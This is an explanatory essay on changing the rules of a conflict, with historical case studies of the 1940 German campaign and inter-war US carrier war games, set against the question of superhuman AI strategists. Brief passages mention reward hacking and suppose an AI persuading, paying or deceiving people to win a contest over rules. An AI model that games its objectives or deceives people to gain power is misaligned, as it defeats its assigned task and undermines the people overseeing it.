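# Changing the rules of a conflict, and whether a more intelligent AI would be better at it

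## What counts as changing the rules of a contest

In the study of conflict, a rule change is an action that alters which moves, arenas or standards of judgment count in a contest. A general who picks the better of two known roads has only chosen well among existing moves, whereas a government that builds a weapon no enemy has planned for, or persuades other governments to treat a familiar act as a crime, has changed the rules. Rule changes matter for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems now beat the best humans at many games with fixed rules, but wars and trade disputes have no such fixed rules. People who think about AI disagree on whether this would hold a very capable system back or help it.

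The difference is easiest to see in chess, because all the rules are written down. The *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2022), published by the international chess federation, fix the number of players, the board of 64 squares, the starting position, the way each piece moves and the ways a game can end, such as a win by checkmate or a draw by stalemate. Every move is either legal or illegal, depending on whether it meets the requirements of the articles on movement. White therefore begins with exactly twenty legal moves, sixteen by pawns and four by knights, and one could list the legal moves at every later turn too.

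Chess is a modelled game, meaning a contest whose players, permitted moves, outcomes and payoffs are all listed in advance. (A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, such as one point for a win and half a point for a draw.) Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what other people decide, works on contests in this form. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) define a game as a description that includes the players' interests and the constraints on their actions, but not what the players actually do. The economist Rasmusen (2009) counts players, actions, payoffs and information as the four essential elements of a game, and calls them together the rules of the game.

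On Rasmusen's account, the modeller describes a situation in those terms. For chess, the modeller can copy the list of legal moves from FIDE. Nobody has published such a list for war, so the modeller has to guess what each side can do, and may leave out the move that decides the war. A move in war therefore counts as a rule change only relative to someone's list, whether an analyst's or the opposing general staff's.

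Once a new weapon exists, anyone can redraw the game to include it, so a game theorist might object that nothing ever changes the rules, since a large enough model would have included the weapon from the start. This is formally right but of little use beforehand. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in a 1987 essay on war games, which the blog Conversable Economist quotes in *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). However rigorous the analysis, Schelling wrote, a person cannot produce "a list of the things that would never occur to him". Game theorists call this condition unawareness, and have built special models for it. It goes deeper than ordinary uncertainty, because a commander who has never conceived of a submarine cannot estimate the probability that the enemy has one or post lookouts, as a commander who was merely unsure could.

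### New means, new arenas, new meanings

Rule changes in conflict come in three main kinds, and each disturbs a different part of the modelled game.

A new means adds an option that nobody had before, as the atomic bomb did in 1945. A new way to organise troops and equipment that both sides already own can have the same effect if the other side has not prepared a response.

A new arena moves the contest to a place or medium where the old strengths count for less, as when states began to damage one another's machinery through computer networks. Armed forces use the word "domain" for an arena with its own means and constraints, such as the air. A change of arena tends to change who takes part as well as what they can do. When states fight through computer networks, for example, software companies become involved whether or not they want to be.

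Giving an act a new legal or political meaning changes how other people judge it, even though the physical act is the same. In 1962 President Kennedy sent warships to stop vessels bound for Cuba and called the operation a quarantine, because a blockade is traditionally an act of war. The ships would have done much the same under either name. Schelling still counted the choice of word as part of the event's significance, since the purpose was to convey American intentions to the Soviet leader, Khrushchev. In Rasmusen's terms, the payoffs change while the actions remain the same, because allies who would have condemned a blockade may support a quarantine.

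These kinds of rule change overlap in practice. At the start of the First World War, armies used aircraft mainly for reconnaissance. The air became an arena of combat once each side sent up fighters to shoot down the other's observers, and lawyers then had to work out what pilots could legally bomb.

### What a player can change and what nobody can

People create some of the limits on a player's choices. The economist Douglass North, in *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance*, called institutions "the rules of the game in a society", meaning the constraints people devise to shape their dealings with one another. In *Institutions* (1991), he divided them into informal constraints, such as taboos, customs and codes of conduct, and formal ones, such as constitutions, laws and property rights. Together with the standard constraints of economics, these determine what he called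 the choice set, the range of options a person has.

The constraints that a player in a conflict might change are mostly habit, expectation, doctrine and law, and they differ in who has to cooperate. A player can drop its own habits alone. Expectations belong to the opponent. An army that guards a mountain range lightly because it expects no attack there gives the attacker an opening, though rarely one that works twice. Doctrine, an armed force's settled teaching on how to fight with what it has, can take years to replace because training, equipment and promotions all follow from it. Changing the law requires a legislature to pass a statute or other states to agree to a treaty. A player can also break the law, and the result then depends on how the others respond.

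Physics, geography and time are different, because a contestant can work around them but can't change them. The Strait of Dover is about 33 kilometres wide at its narrowest, as it was in Napoleon's time. Aircraft made it easier to cross but didn't change its width. Similarly, a good planner can shorten the schedule for building a fleet but can't go back and start earlier.

Even here the division is not entirely clean. The political economist Elinor Ostrom devised a framework for studying how people govern themselves, in which rules, the attributes of the community, and biophysical conditions shape any situation where people act. *Laws, norms, and the Institutional Analysis and Development framework* points out that the results of action feed back on all three. People change biophysical conditions when they dig canals or lay minefields, for example. Geography is usually fixed over a campaign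 but can change somewhat over a century. The laws of physics are permanent, but knowledge of them grows, and a player may mistake a limit of current knowledge for a physical limit. The atomic bomb of 1945 used the splitting of uranium nuclei, a process nobody had identified before the end of 1938.

Ostrom's framework also separates three levels of choice. People act under existing rules at the operational level, make those rules at the policy level, and decide who may make them at the constitutional level. A shipping company acts at the operational level when it cuts its fares, at the policy level when it lobbies for a tariff on foreign ships, and at the constitutional level when it campaigns to change who appoints the tariff board. The meta-game is the contest over what the rules are and who may change them, so it includes both the policy and constitutional levels.

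Chess also has a meta-game, but it is separate from play. FIDE's General Assembly approved an edition of the Laws in August 2022 and applied it from January 2023, and a player who was losing a game could not call a vote to change the rules. States at war argue during the fighting about which weapons are lawful, who counts as a combatant and what would amount to victory, and no arbiter can pause the war while they argue.

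### Surprising moves, and the blurred border

A move can surprise an opponent without changing the rules. In his 1967 essay *What Is a Game?*, the philosopher Bernard Suits used draw poker as an example. The rules allow a player who holds a pair and an ace to keep the ace with the pair or discard it, though one play is usually better. Rules limit how players may try to win, but players still choose among the permitted plays, and all the skill in the game lies in that choice.

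A move can be new and surprising without changing the rules of a contest. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program DeepMind built to play the board game Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and its thirty-seventh move in the second game astonished experts. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, offered Move 37 as an example of novel, creative strategy in *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (Hassabis, 2024). It was creative, but AlphaGo found it among the moves that the rules already allowed any player to make. Hassabis has drawn a similar distinction. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he proposed that inventing a game as elegant as Go would be a harder test of invention than finding a great new strategy in it.

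The border between the two is still blurred, as chess shows. FIDE concedes in the preface to its Laws that they "cannot cover all possible situations", and leaves the gaps to arbiters, who reason from similar cases. The Laws also set penalties for breaking them. When a player completes an illegal move, the arbiter restores the earlier position and gives the opponent two extra minutes; a second illegal move by the same player normally loses the game. To someone in the tournament hall, a first illegal move looks like one more option with a known penalty. Whether it lies outside the game depends on whether the observer consults only the articles on how pieces move or the whole code with its penalties. Even the whole code covers fewer actions than are open to two people in a hall, who could also bribe or drug each other.

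Software raises the same difficulty. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes effective strategies that experts had not anticipated from reward hacking, in which a system meets the literal objective but violates the spirit of the task. For example, a program playing a boat-racing game for points might circle the same few targets forever and never finish the race. The code allows this, but the programmer wanted a race, so from the programmer's point of view the program has changed the contest.

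War has no code to settle such disputes. The most workable test is how far an act falls outside the options the opponent had listed and planned against. An attack at dawn when the enemy expected one at noon barely qualifies as a rule change, while an attack with a weapon the enemy believed impossible qualifies fully. Much of military history falls between these two cases.

### The question about AI

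A language model is an AI system trained to predict text, which people can set to reason, plan and act through tools. The training sounds narrow, but Silver and Sutton (2025) note in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that a single model can write poetry, solve physics problems, diagnose medical conditions and summarise legal documents. An AI agent is a system, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps. It takes an action, such as running a program or filling in a form on a website, and uses the result to choose the next action.

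Superhuman means better than the best humans at a stated task. Stockfish, a chess program, has a rating of about 3653, which Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts at nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the strongest human player in history. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated *d* points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) of the available points. For a gap of 800, that is 1/101, or about one point in a hundred games. This figure is rough because engines and humans mostly play in separate pools. Superhuman play can also be much less dominant. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for an online strategy game that beat the two strongest humans 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18, so it lost about a quarter of its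 games to one and more than a third to the other.

The chess engine Stockfish plays better than any human but cannot negotiate a treaty, so being superhuman at one task does not imply being superhuman at others. Debates about conflict concern a more broadly superhuman AI, which would surpass the best humans at most intellectual work, including engineering, persuasion and planning.

For decades, researchers built systems that each mastered one game, such as backgammon, Go or poker, largely by having them play against themselves. More recently, they have also tested general-purpose language models on games with fixed rules, as the survey of earlier work in *GENSTRAT* (2026) shows. *GENSTRAT* itself uses a program to generate new rules for each game, but a game that is new to the player is still a modelled game if the player cannot change it.

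The successes share three features that Hassabis looks for in a problem before he considers it suitable for present methods: an enormous space of possible combinations, enough data or a good enough simulator to learn the shape of that space, and a clear objective to maximise. Games have all three. Straka and colleagues trained their agent for seven days on four graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computation, and their simulator can run more than 40 million frames per second on a single one. The simulator uses exactly the rules of a real match, and every match has a winner.

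On one reading, open conflict takes these advantages away. A state fights few wars, and each differs from the last, so data are scarce. A simulator contains only the moves its builders thought of, so it is least reliable for moves that change the rules. The parties to a war often disagree for years about who won, so the score is disputed too. Silver and Sutton, who helped create the methods behind the game-playing systems, wrote that agents of that type never progressed from closed problems with precisely defined rewards to open-ended problems whose rewards seem ill-defined.

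The other reading starts from the same openness but draws the opposite conclusion. In chess, the best player in the world can do nothing worse to an opponent than checkmate. When the possible moves are unlimited, a player who is better at searching them has more to find, and opponents can prepare only for moves they have thought of. Silver and Sutton lend support to this reading too, since they expect the gap to close once agents learn from their own experience of the world, and expect such agents to "discover strategies that might never occur to a human".

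Both readings accept that real conflict is open. They disagree about what it takes to find a rule change that works against opponents who respond, which may be called strategic inventiveness. If this ability depends mainly on thought, a more intelligent player should have more of it. If it depends mainly on long experience with particular armies, courts and markets, or on resource-intensive trial and error, extra intelligence may add little. A player that finds a rule change may also be unable to make it. New laws and weapons require legislatures and factories, which humans run for now. So an AI could be the more inventive player and still lose the meta-game, unless it could persuade, pay or deceive the people whose consent it needed.

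## German armoured warfare and the fall of France, 1919–1941

The fall of France in 1940 is the best-known case of an army winning by using familiar equipment in a new way. Germany attacked France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on 10 May, and six weeks later France signed an armistice. Both sides had tanks, aircraft and radios, and the Allies had more tanks. Foreign observers called the German campaign "blitzkrieg" (lightning war), and for decades most accounts treated it as a method the Germans had worked out in secret beforehand. *The Blitzkrieg Legend* (Frieser 2013, first published in German in 1995) rejected most of that story. If Frieser is right, it is less clear that the campaign changed the rules at all.

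### What each army learned from the First World War

The Treaty of Versailles of 1919 limited the German army to 100,000 men and forbade it tanks and aircraft. That December General Hans von Seeckt, who ran the disguised successor to the General Staff, ordered committees of officers to study the First World War. According to *Transformation of the German Reichsheer*, a thesis from the US Army's staff college, each chairman wrote up a topic, such as air power or river crossings, and had to cover both the wartime experience and new problems that nobody had solved. Seven committees dealt with leadership alone.

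The committee on offensive strategy traced the deadlock in the West to a difference in speed. Attackers could break into a trench system, but they crossed it so slowly that the defender had time to bring up reserves by rail and close the gap. Seeckt's manual of 1921 covered tanks and aircraft that Germany did not have, and soldiers used motor cars in their place on manoeuvres. It also told commanders to state the result they wanted and leave the method to the officer on the spot. This practice, called *Auftragstaktik*, was already an old tradition in the German army. One infantry regulation treated inaction as a worse fault than choosing the wrong means.

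The German army therefore had a system of command suited to fast movement before it had fast-moving forces. Tanks came in the 1930s, and Heinz Guderian, the best-known advocate of armoured forces, made sure they carried radios. The army grouped the tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers in panzer divisions.

The French drew a careful lesson from the First World War, as Ng explains in *The Twenty Years Armistice and the "Mechanical Force"*. The staff-college thesis is therefore unfair to them in claiming that the Allies, and especially the French, did little to learn from it. France had lost so many men that it had only about half the recruits it should have had from 1936 to 1940. Military service fell to a single year in 1928 and returned to two only in 1935, so a wartime army would consist largely of hastily mobilised conscripts. Artillery had also done the most to win the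 battles of 1918. French generals concluded that they should fight a "methodical battle", in which senior commanders planned the pace, the halts and the movement of the guns beforehand, and infantry advanced under prepared fire. This saved lives and suited half-trained troops, but it gave junior officers little practice in acting without orders.

The French had also considered attacking with independent armoured units. General Debeney, a former chief of the General Staff, discussed such an offensive in 1935. By Ng's account, he expected it to bring news of victories at first, but within days the units would be calling in vain for rescue.

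### Similar machines, different uses

Ng's figures for the two tank forces, with the count of divisions that Shuster (2023), in *Trying Not to Lose It*, gives, look like this for May 1940:

| | Germany | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Divisions of all kinds | 135 | 151 (all Allies) |
| Tanks | about 2,500 | about 4,100 (France alone) |
| Tanks in armoured or mechanised divisions | about 2,500, in ten divisions | about 1,000, in six divisions (France alone) |

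The best French tanks, the SOMUA S-35 and the Char B1, had thicker armour and better guns than the best German ones, the Panzer III and IV, but most French tanks served in battalions scattered among the infantry. Six French divisions did concentrate their tanks. Three were light mechanised divisions much like the German panzer divisions. The other three were heavier formations meant for planned breakthroughs, which had no reconnaissance units of their own and were constantly short of fuel. Few French tanks had radios, and the commander usually had to work the gun as well as direct the crew. According to *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, HistoryNet's 2006 review of Frieser's book, the German army had no less than twelve times as many trained radio operators as the French army.

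The German and French air forces differed in a similar way. The Germans committed about 2,500 aircraft to the opening battle. The French committed about 900 and held the rest back for a long war. The British contributed some 400 and the Belgians 120. German airmen bombed in direct support of the ground attack, a job that French doctrine left to artillery.

The battles of Hannut and Gembloux, in central Belgium, help to separate the effect of the machines from that of how and where the armies used them. The French light mechanised divisions fought there as whole divisions, where their generals expected the enemy, and Ng finds that they inflicted about as much damage as they suffered. The comparison is rough, because the German attack in Belgium was secondary. Still, after these battles it is hard to argue that massed panzers were unbeatable in themselves. They won decisively further south,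 where no comparable French force was waiting.

### From the Ardennes to the Channel

The Allied commander, General Maurice Gamelin, expected the main German attack to come through central Belgium, as in 1914. Shuster describes three versions of his plan, each of which sent the best French and British troops further into the Low Countries. They were to advance to the river Escaut in the first version (September 1939), the river Dyle in the second (November) and Breda in the Netherlands in the third (March 1940). Gamelin wanted to keep the fighting away from France's northern industry, keep Britain in the war, and add 22 Belgian and 10 Dutch divisions to his own. To reach Breda, he used the Seventh Army, which he had earlier held in reserve near Reims. General Georges, who commanded the front, warned that the main attack might come in the centre and that he would have no reserves to meet it,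 but Gamelin overruled him.

Gamelin had at first guessed correctly, since the original German plan put the main effort in Belgium. Hitler found that plan too predictable and took up an idea from General Erich von Manstein, who distrusted the most logical plan because the enemy could arrive at it by the same reasoning. Under the new plan, the attack in the north would go ahead as a lure. Most of the armour would pass through the Ardennes, wooded hills that the French considered a strong natural defence. It would then cross the river Meuse around Sedan and drive to the Channel behind the Allied armies in Belgium.

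Gamelin had considered an attack through Luxembourg and the Ardennes, but he pictured it turning south behind the Maginot Line, the fortifications along the German border. He did not raise it at the Allied planning meetings that November. Three of the weakest French divisions held the sector. The French also had warnings. *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'*, a review of the historian's book on the campaign, describes how French intelligence services passed on reports of troop movements one by one, with nobody assigned to combine them. False alarms over the winter had made each new report easier to discount.

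On 10 May the Allies advanced into Belgium on schedule and met little opposition. Meanwhile, German columns jammed the narrow Ardennes roads, and Allied aircraft largely left them alone. On 13 May German troops crossed the Meuse at Sedan, Monthermé and Dinant. The next day Guderian turned west from Sedan on his own initiative, without waiting for the infantry, and on 20 May German tanks reached the Channel coast.

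According to HistoryNet, German units typically acted on orders within minutes, while the French rarely took less than two or three days. Guderian advanced a little over 200 kilometres in six days, roughly 35 kilometres a day, so a French order that took two days to carry out could send troops to a line the Germans had left some 70 kilometres behind. Gamelin's headquarters had no radio and relied on telephones and messengers. French commanders moved the heavy tanks of one armoured division away from Sedan to relieve a fort under diversionary attack, although the German breakthrough was only about 16 kilometres away. The Seventh Army was 240 kilometres to the north.

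Hitler halted the tanks short of Dunkirk, and more than 300,000 British and French soldiers escaped the encirclement by sea. But France had lost its best troops and could not replace them before the Germans turned south in June.

### Why one army changed its doctrine and the other did not

Posen, in *The Sources of Military Doctrine*, tests two theories on France, Britain and Germany between the wars. In organization theory, doctrine stagnates because officers have built their careers on existing routines and prefer to keep them. In balance of power theory, a growing threat from another state leads civilian leaders to look harder at their own army and force it to change, often with the help of dissident officers who supply the expertise politicians lack. Posen gives somewhat more weight to balance of power theory, and finds innovation mainly where a serious threat led civilians to intervene.

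French politicians responded to the obvious German threat mainly with money. The government approved 14 billion francs for arms in 1936 and another 12 billion in 1938. It left doctrine to the generals, and Prime Minister Daladier gave Gamelin a free hand with the plan. The more ambitious schemes for armoured forces would have required a professional army, which politicians distrusted because they remembered earlier military coups. Nobody outside the army challenged its doctrine, and it hardly changed, as organization theory predicts. To explain why such a threatened state did not push its generals harder, Posen argues that France responded to the German danger by looking for allies to share the burden of defence. Gamelin's efforts to add British, Belgian and Dutch divisions fit this explanation well.

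Germany is a harder case for Posen's theory. Fear of stronger neighbours did drive reform, since Seeckt wanted a small, mobile army that could hold off France or Poland while reserves mobilised. But Hitler, the civilian who is supposed to have intervened, arrived late. The military historian Citino credits Seeckt, General Groener and Colonel Lutz with reforming doctrine in a way that prepared for Hitler's rearmament. *Blitzkrieg From the Ground Up* agrees that Hitler had little influence on how the army trained to fight, although he pushed hard to expand it. His intervention mattered more in the choice of Manstein's plan, which was a separate matter from doctrine. The German case therefore supports the part of Posen's theory about threats much better than the part about civilians. The political scientist Stephen Rosen later looked for an explanation inside the services, in the promotion paths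 open to officers with new ideas.

### Frieser's revision, and what is left of the rule change

On Frieser's account, most German generals expected another long war of attrition, which they thought they would probably lose, and did not plan a lightning war. The Ardennes plan was a gamble in place of a strategy, which Germany lacked, and HistoryNet's reviewer agrees that a merely decent Allied performance should have stopped it. The victory astonished the Germans too. They had hardly used the word "blitzkrieg" before, and never as a precise term of doctrine. Marine Corps Association's *Operational Art and Maneuver Warfare* attributes much of the later legend to the British writer Basil Liddell Hart and to Guderian's self-serving memoirs. In *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, the American officer Richardson likewise finds no major breakthrough in the art of conducting campaigns.

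Critics reply that Frieser proves less than he thinks. HistoryNet's reviewer remarked that the fast, daring and bewildering attack he describes sounded rather like blitzkrieg. Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* is too admiring of Hitler's judgement, but it makes a more interesting objection. Although Guderian disobeyed his superiors at Sedan, German training had taught officers to seize such chances without waiting for permission. Nobody could have predicted his particular decision, yet the army had spent years making decisions of that kind more likely. The essay also argues, less convincingly, that a long run of luck for one side usually means that side was better prepared. Historians study this campaign so closely because the gamble succeeded, and a few French bombers over the Ardennes roads might have changed the outcome.

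Frieser's evidence rules out the idea that someone in Berlin designed a new kind of war and then carried it out. The campaign also fell only partly outside what the French had planned against. They knew about tanks, Gamelin had thought of an attack through the Ardennes, and Debeney had thought of armour running ahead of its infantry. The French had conceived of each piece separately and judged it unlikely or suicidal, so strictly speaking they were not unaware. But they had no plan for the combination, at a speed that made their way of issuing orders useless. Game theorists have since modelled the campaign as a hypergame, in which each side sees a different game.

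In that limited sense the Germans did change the rules, which required both Manstein's plan and an army able to carry it out. Manstein, a talented staff officer, developed the plan in a few months using maps and a good guess about how the enemy was thinking. A more intelligent planner, human or machine, might have found it sooner. But training thousands of officers and sergeants to act sensibly without orders took most of two decades. Gross (2011), in *Development of Operational Thinking in the German Army*, attributes German successes in both world wars mainly to soldiers and officers in the field, and less to the general staff. If the Germans had used Manstein's plan with the French system of command, their attack would probably have stalled on the Meuse.

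### Copying, countering and the Soviet campaign

Other armies quickly understood what had happened. By June 1940 the Soviet theorist Georgii Isserson had finished a book on the new forms of combat, drawing on the German invasion of Poland the year before. In late 1939 the Red Army had decided to break up its large tank corps, but in the summer of 1940 it began to form even larger mechanised corps. The United States created its Armored Force that July, and its War Department later published *The German Armored Army*, a detailed study of how the Germans grouped their tanks. The French adapted within weeks. In early June they held villages and woods as strongpoints that could fight on after tanks had passed them. These inflicted heavy losses on the Germans for several days, but by then France had too few divisions left to hold the line.

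Copying the organisation was much easier than making it work. When Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, many of the new Soviet corps lacked tanks, trucks, radios and trained crews. German armoured forces surrounded and captured hundreds of thousands of Soviet soldiers that summer, more than a year after Germany had shown the method in France. The method was no longer a surprise, although the date of the invasion still was, because Stalin had refused to believe the warnings.

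At first, distance did more to stop the Germans than imitation of their methods did. Gross explains that German planners had built their supply system for quick battles within 100 to 200 kilometres of the border. Sedan is a little over 200 kilometres from the Channel, but Moscow was about 1,000 kilometres from where the invasion began. The front also grew wider as the army moved east. Only a minority of German divisions were motorised, so the tanks repeatedly outran the infantry who were supposed to close the encirclements, and many Soviet soldiers escaped. The Soviet Union, unlike France, had the space to retreat and the men to raise new armies.

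After 1940 the German leadership believed it had a method for winning wars. Gross traces the neglect of supply to a much older habit of planning for quick battles, and attributes the generals' confidence about fighting the Soviet Union to their experience of the Russian army in the First World War. Frieser, quoted in Weapons and Warfare, calls the French campaign an improvised but successful blitzkrieg and the campaign in Russia "a planned but unsuccessful one". When the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow in the winter of 1941, the Germans had prepared very little for mobile defence and had to improvise again.

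## American aircraft carriers and the war games that shaped them, 1919–1944

In 1919 the US Navy had no aircraft carriers, and its admirals, like those of other navies, expected battleships to decide any war at sea. By 1944 carriers were the core of the American fleet. Unlike the German army, which had developed its methods on manoeuvres and in the field, American naval officers worked out a good part of theirs with models on a table, some of it before they had a carrier at sea. Their work is therefore a useful test of whether people can find a new way of fighting inside a modelled game.

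In *Winning a Future War* (2017), the naval analyst Norman Friedman examines all the surviving games of the senior course at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island. He argues that they made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution to the fleet that won the Pacific War. Most earlier historians paid the games little attention or rated them less highly than he does.

### The board and the rule book

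The players were serving officers who spent a year at the college. They played strategic games on ocean charts and tactical games with model ships on a large table marked in squares, and later on a marked floor. Each student first wrote an "estimate of the situation", which listed what the enemy might do and what his own side could do about it, and then drafted orders. In the chart games, he handed in a tracing of his ships' tracks for each move. The staff, acting as umpires, copied the tracings on to a master chart to see whether the fleets had met. Each move in a tactical battle represented three minutes, and in some games screens hid the enemy until the fighting began.

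Students at Newport took turns on both sides, and each faced an intelligent opponent who was trying to make their plan fail. The American fleet was Blue, the Japanese Orange and the British Red, and the staff assumed that all three had equally good crews. In the Hoover Institution's *Wargaming the Pacific* (2026), Friedman contrasts the Newport games with British ones, in which officers rehearsed their own plan and asked what might go wrong. He suspects Japanese games worked the same way as the British ones.

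The umpires worked out damage from tables that the college first drew up in 1922. They measured it in penetrating hits from a 14-inch gun, and counted hits from other weapons as multiples or fractions of one. Each ship had a "life" of a set number of these hits and sank when it had taken that many. A large carrier had a life of twelve, but under the 1923 rules two 100-pound bombs were enough to wreck its flight deck, which only a shipyard could repair. Carriers were therefore much easier to disable than to sink, and this shaped much of what the players learned about air warfare.

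### Why the first strike mattered

Admiral William Sims, the college's president, told a congressional committee in February 1921 that he would give half his students a fleet with carriers and the other half a fleet of battleships, and "play the thing out". He already leaned toward carriers. Horwood and Price (2021), in *'A Fundamental Weapon'*, quote him suggesting at the same hearing that the carrier might become more powerful than the battleship, a view he owed partly to reports of British progress.

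In a war game in early 1924, Blue had to bring a convoy from Guam to the Philippines. Each side had one carrier, and probably none of the players was a pilot. Orange's commander had planned mainly on a night torpedo attack by ships, but both sides were soon searching for the other's carrier. Blue's aircraft found Orange's carrier and dropped 66 bombs. Eight hit, destroying the flight deck and leaving Orange's airborne planes with nowhere to land. Blue had also lost seventeen fighters, which ran out of fuel while waiting to land and came down in the sea.

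In a game the next year, two large American carriers met six smaller British ones, and both American flight decks were wrecked. Friedman says four of the British carriers were put out of action, while Horwood and Price say all six still worked. Either way, Red, the British side, controlled the air. Its aircraft could watch where shells fell and correct its battleships' aim, which let them fire from 22 to 24 kilometres, a range at which the guns of Blue, the American side, were ineffective. At this stage officers valued control of the air mainly because it made their guns more effective.

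They also saw that a carrier might get only one chance to attack. Defending fighters were unreliable, and a few bombs would put a carrier out of action, so the side that struck first with enough aircraft could hope to keep its own flight decks usable. A large strike required a fast launch, because the first planes up burned fuel while they waited for the rest. Under the 1925 rules, a torpedo plane normally needed two minutes to take off. Launching thirty would have taken an hour, and the first would have used half of its two-hour fuel supply by then. Under the 1929 rules, the interval was fifteen seconds, so the same thirty could take off in seven and a half minutes.

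### Reeves and the *Langley*

Much of that improvement came from Captain Joseph Reeves. He almost certainly commanded Blue's aircraft in the 1924 game, and he then ran the college's tactics department. In September 1925, after a short course for aviation observers, he took charge of the battle fleet's aircraft, which in practice meant the *Langley*, a converted coal ship with eight planes.

The *Langley*'s crew used to lower each plane into the hangar before the next could land. That December they took 35 minutes to recover ten planes, which the navy thought excellent. Reeves had them push each plane to the front of the deck instead, behind a wire barrier that protected the parked aircraft from the next plane to land. By August 1926 a landing took 90 seconds. The pilots resented Reeves, who was not a pilot, for making a dangerous job more dangerous, but faster landings allowed a carrier to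 operate more planes. Planes have to land one at a time before their fuel runs out, so the most a carrier can operate is roughly their flying time divided by the time per landing. With two hours' fuel, that is 34 planes at the old pace and 80 at the new one, if the deck can hold them. Parking planes on deck also made room for more of them, and Reeves expected to raise the *Langley*'s complement to 28.

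Nobody could have made this discovery at the game table, since the rule book fixed the landing interval. A player could lose seventeen fighters because of the interval but could not shorten it. Reeves shortened it on a real ship, and the college then updated its rules. By 1933 the interval in the rules was down to half a minute. Friedman believes the games inspired Reeves. That is a reasonable inference, but no record of Reeves's reaction to the games survives, and his student thesis was about battleship gunnery.

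Other discoveries needed no change to the rules. Players could already place ships as they liked, and in 1922 a student, Commander Roscoe MacFall, arranged his fleet in concentric circles instead of the usual columns, so that it could turn in any direction without confusion and defend itself on all sides. Chester Nimitz, a fellow student who later commanded the Pacific Fleet, persuaded the navy to try the formation at sea, and by 1930 it was standard.

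### From the battle line to independent carriers

The 1922 Washington Treaty, which limited the size of navies, left the United States 69,000 tons for new carriers in addition to the two large ones it was already converting. The navy could build three ships of 23,000 tons or five of 13,800. The 1925 game favoured the smaller ships, because a few bombs disabled a large carrier as easily as a small one and five decks could launch planes faster than three. In 1927 the General Board, the senior officers who advised on ship design, chose the five smaller ships. The first, the *Ranger*, gave up armour and some speed to carry more aircraft.

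Full-scale exercises soon cast doubt on that choice. The two large conversions, the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, had joined the fleet by the end of 1928. In an exercise in January 1929, the *Saratoga* operated largely independently of the battleships and launched a surprise air attack on the Panama Canal, although the defenders had more fighters. The *Ranger*, with a speed of 29.6 knots to the *Saratoga*'s 33, was poorly suited to such raids. *Carrier Evolution VI* describes another exercise in which the *Lexington*'s planes damaged the *Saratoga*'s deck, hit her again before her crew could move their aircraft to the usable end, and then disabled the *Langley* with flights of fifteen and twelve planes. The exercises at sea showed the advantage of striking first as clearly as the games at Newport had.

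By 1931 the college had revised its advice. Its new president, Admiral Harris Laning, argued against building another carrier to accompany the battleships, and the college reported that carriers that stayed in sight of their own battle line generally lost their flight decks. The navy built the *Yorktown* and the *Enterprise*, which were larger, faster and better protected than the *Ranger*. They kept one of the *Ranger*'s best features, a light wooden flight deck on a steel frame. Lieutenant Forrest Sherman, who worked on carrier design at the college, had asked for a deck that could be repaired quickly, and the designers found that a crew could patch this one at sea. The college's damage rules, which treated flight decks as fragile, had led to this better deck, and in 1937 the college rewrote them to allow for such repairs.

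None of this turned the navy into a carrier fleet before the war. The college lost much of its influence after 1934, when it moved from the office of the navy's professional head into the school system, and the building programme of 1939–40 favoured battleships. Carriers became the admirals' main weapon only after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 sank or disabled much of the American battle line. Many of those admirals had already used carriers in the college's war games. At Midway in June 1942, three American carriers had about as many aircraft as four Japanese ones, largely because of Reeves's deck parking.

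Two years later, at the Battle of the Philippine Sea, the Americans had fifteen carriers and about 900 aircraft. The Japanese found them first, which in the old games would probably have meant wrecked flight decks. But controllers now used radar to direct the American fighters, which destroyed most of the attackers. The inter-war rule books had not covered radar, but they had allowed for very heavy losses of aircraft, and the US Navy had trained pilots in large numbers, while Japan trained few until 1944.

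### Promotion as a condition of change

War games alone do not explain why ambitious officers staked their careers on aircraft. Stephen Rosen's *Winning the Next War* (1991) argues that armed forces innovate in peacetime when respected senior officers see that the conditions of war are changing and form a new idea of how to win. These senior officers then turn the idea into specific tasks at which officers must excel, and create a path to high rank for those who do. Without that path, the young specialists retire as junior officers, and officers from the old speciality continue to choose the admirals.

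The carrier fits this account well. Admiral William Moffett, who led the navy's Bureau of Aeronautics, and Reeves were both respected in the navy before they took up aviation. The new idea of how to win was to destroy the enemy's carriers first, and handling aircraft quickly on deck became one of the tasks. From 1926 the law also required that an aviator command each carrier, so a young officer who learned to fly no longer gave up his chance of commanding a large ship. Older officers could qualify too. William Halsey came to Newport as a destroyer specialist, left looking for aviation training, and went on to command carrier forces in the Pacific.

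Yet Congress passed that law after the army airman Billy Mitchell campaigned publicly to merge all military aviation into a single air force. The navy feared losing its aircraft, which gave it a strong reason to take them seriously. Civilian pressure therefore mattered more than Rosen's theory suggests, which is a point in favour of Posen's rival account.

### Why the Royal Navy fell behind

Britain started well ahead of the United States. According to Invention & Technology's *How They Got Planes On Ship*, HMS *Argus* was on sea trials when the First World War ended, and Admiral Beatty had planned to send torpedo planes from her against the German fleet at anchor. By the Second World War, American carriers operated many more aircraft than British carriers did, and the aircraft were generally better.

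The usual explanation is that the Royal Air Force, created in April 1918, absorbed the navy's air arm and most of the officers who understood naval flying. This left the Admiralty with few senior airmen to argue for carriers and no promotion path to produce more. The Admiralty did not regain full control of its air arm until 1939. The air force also competed with the navy for money.

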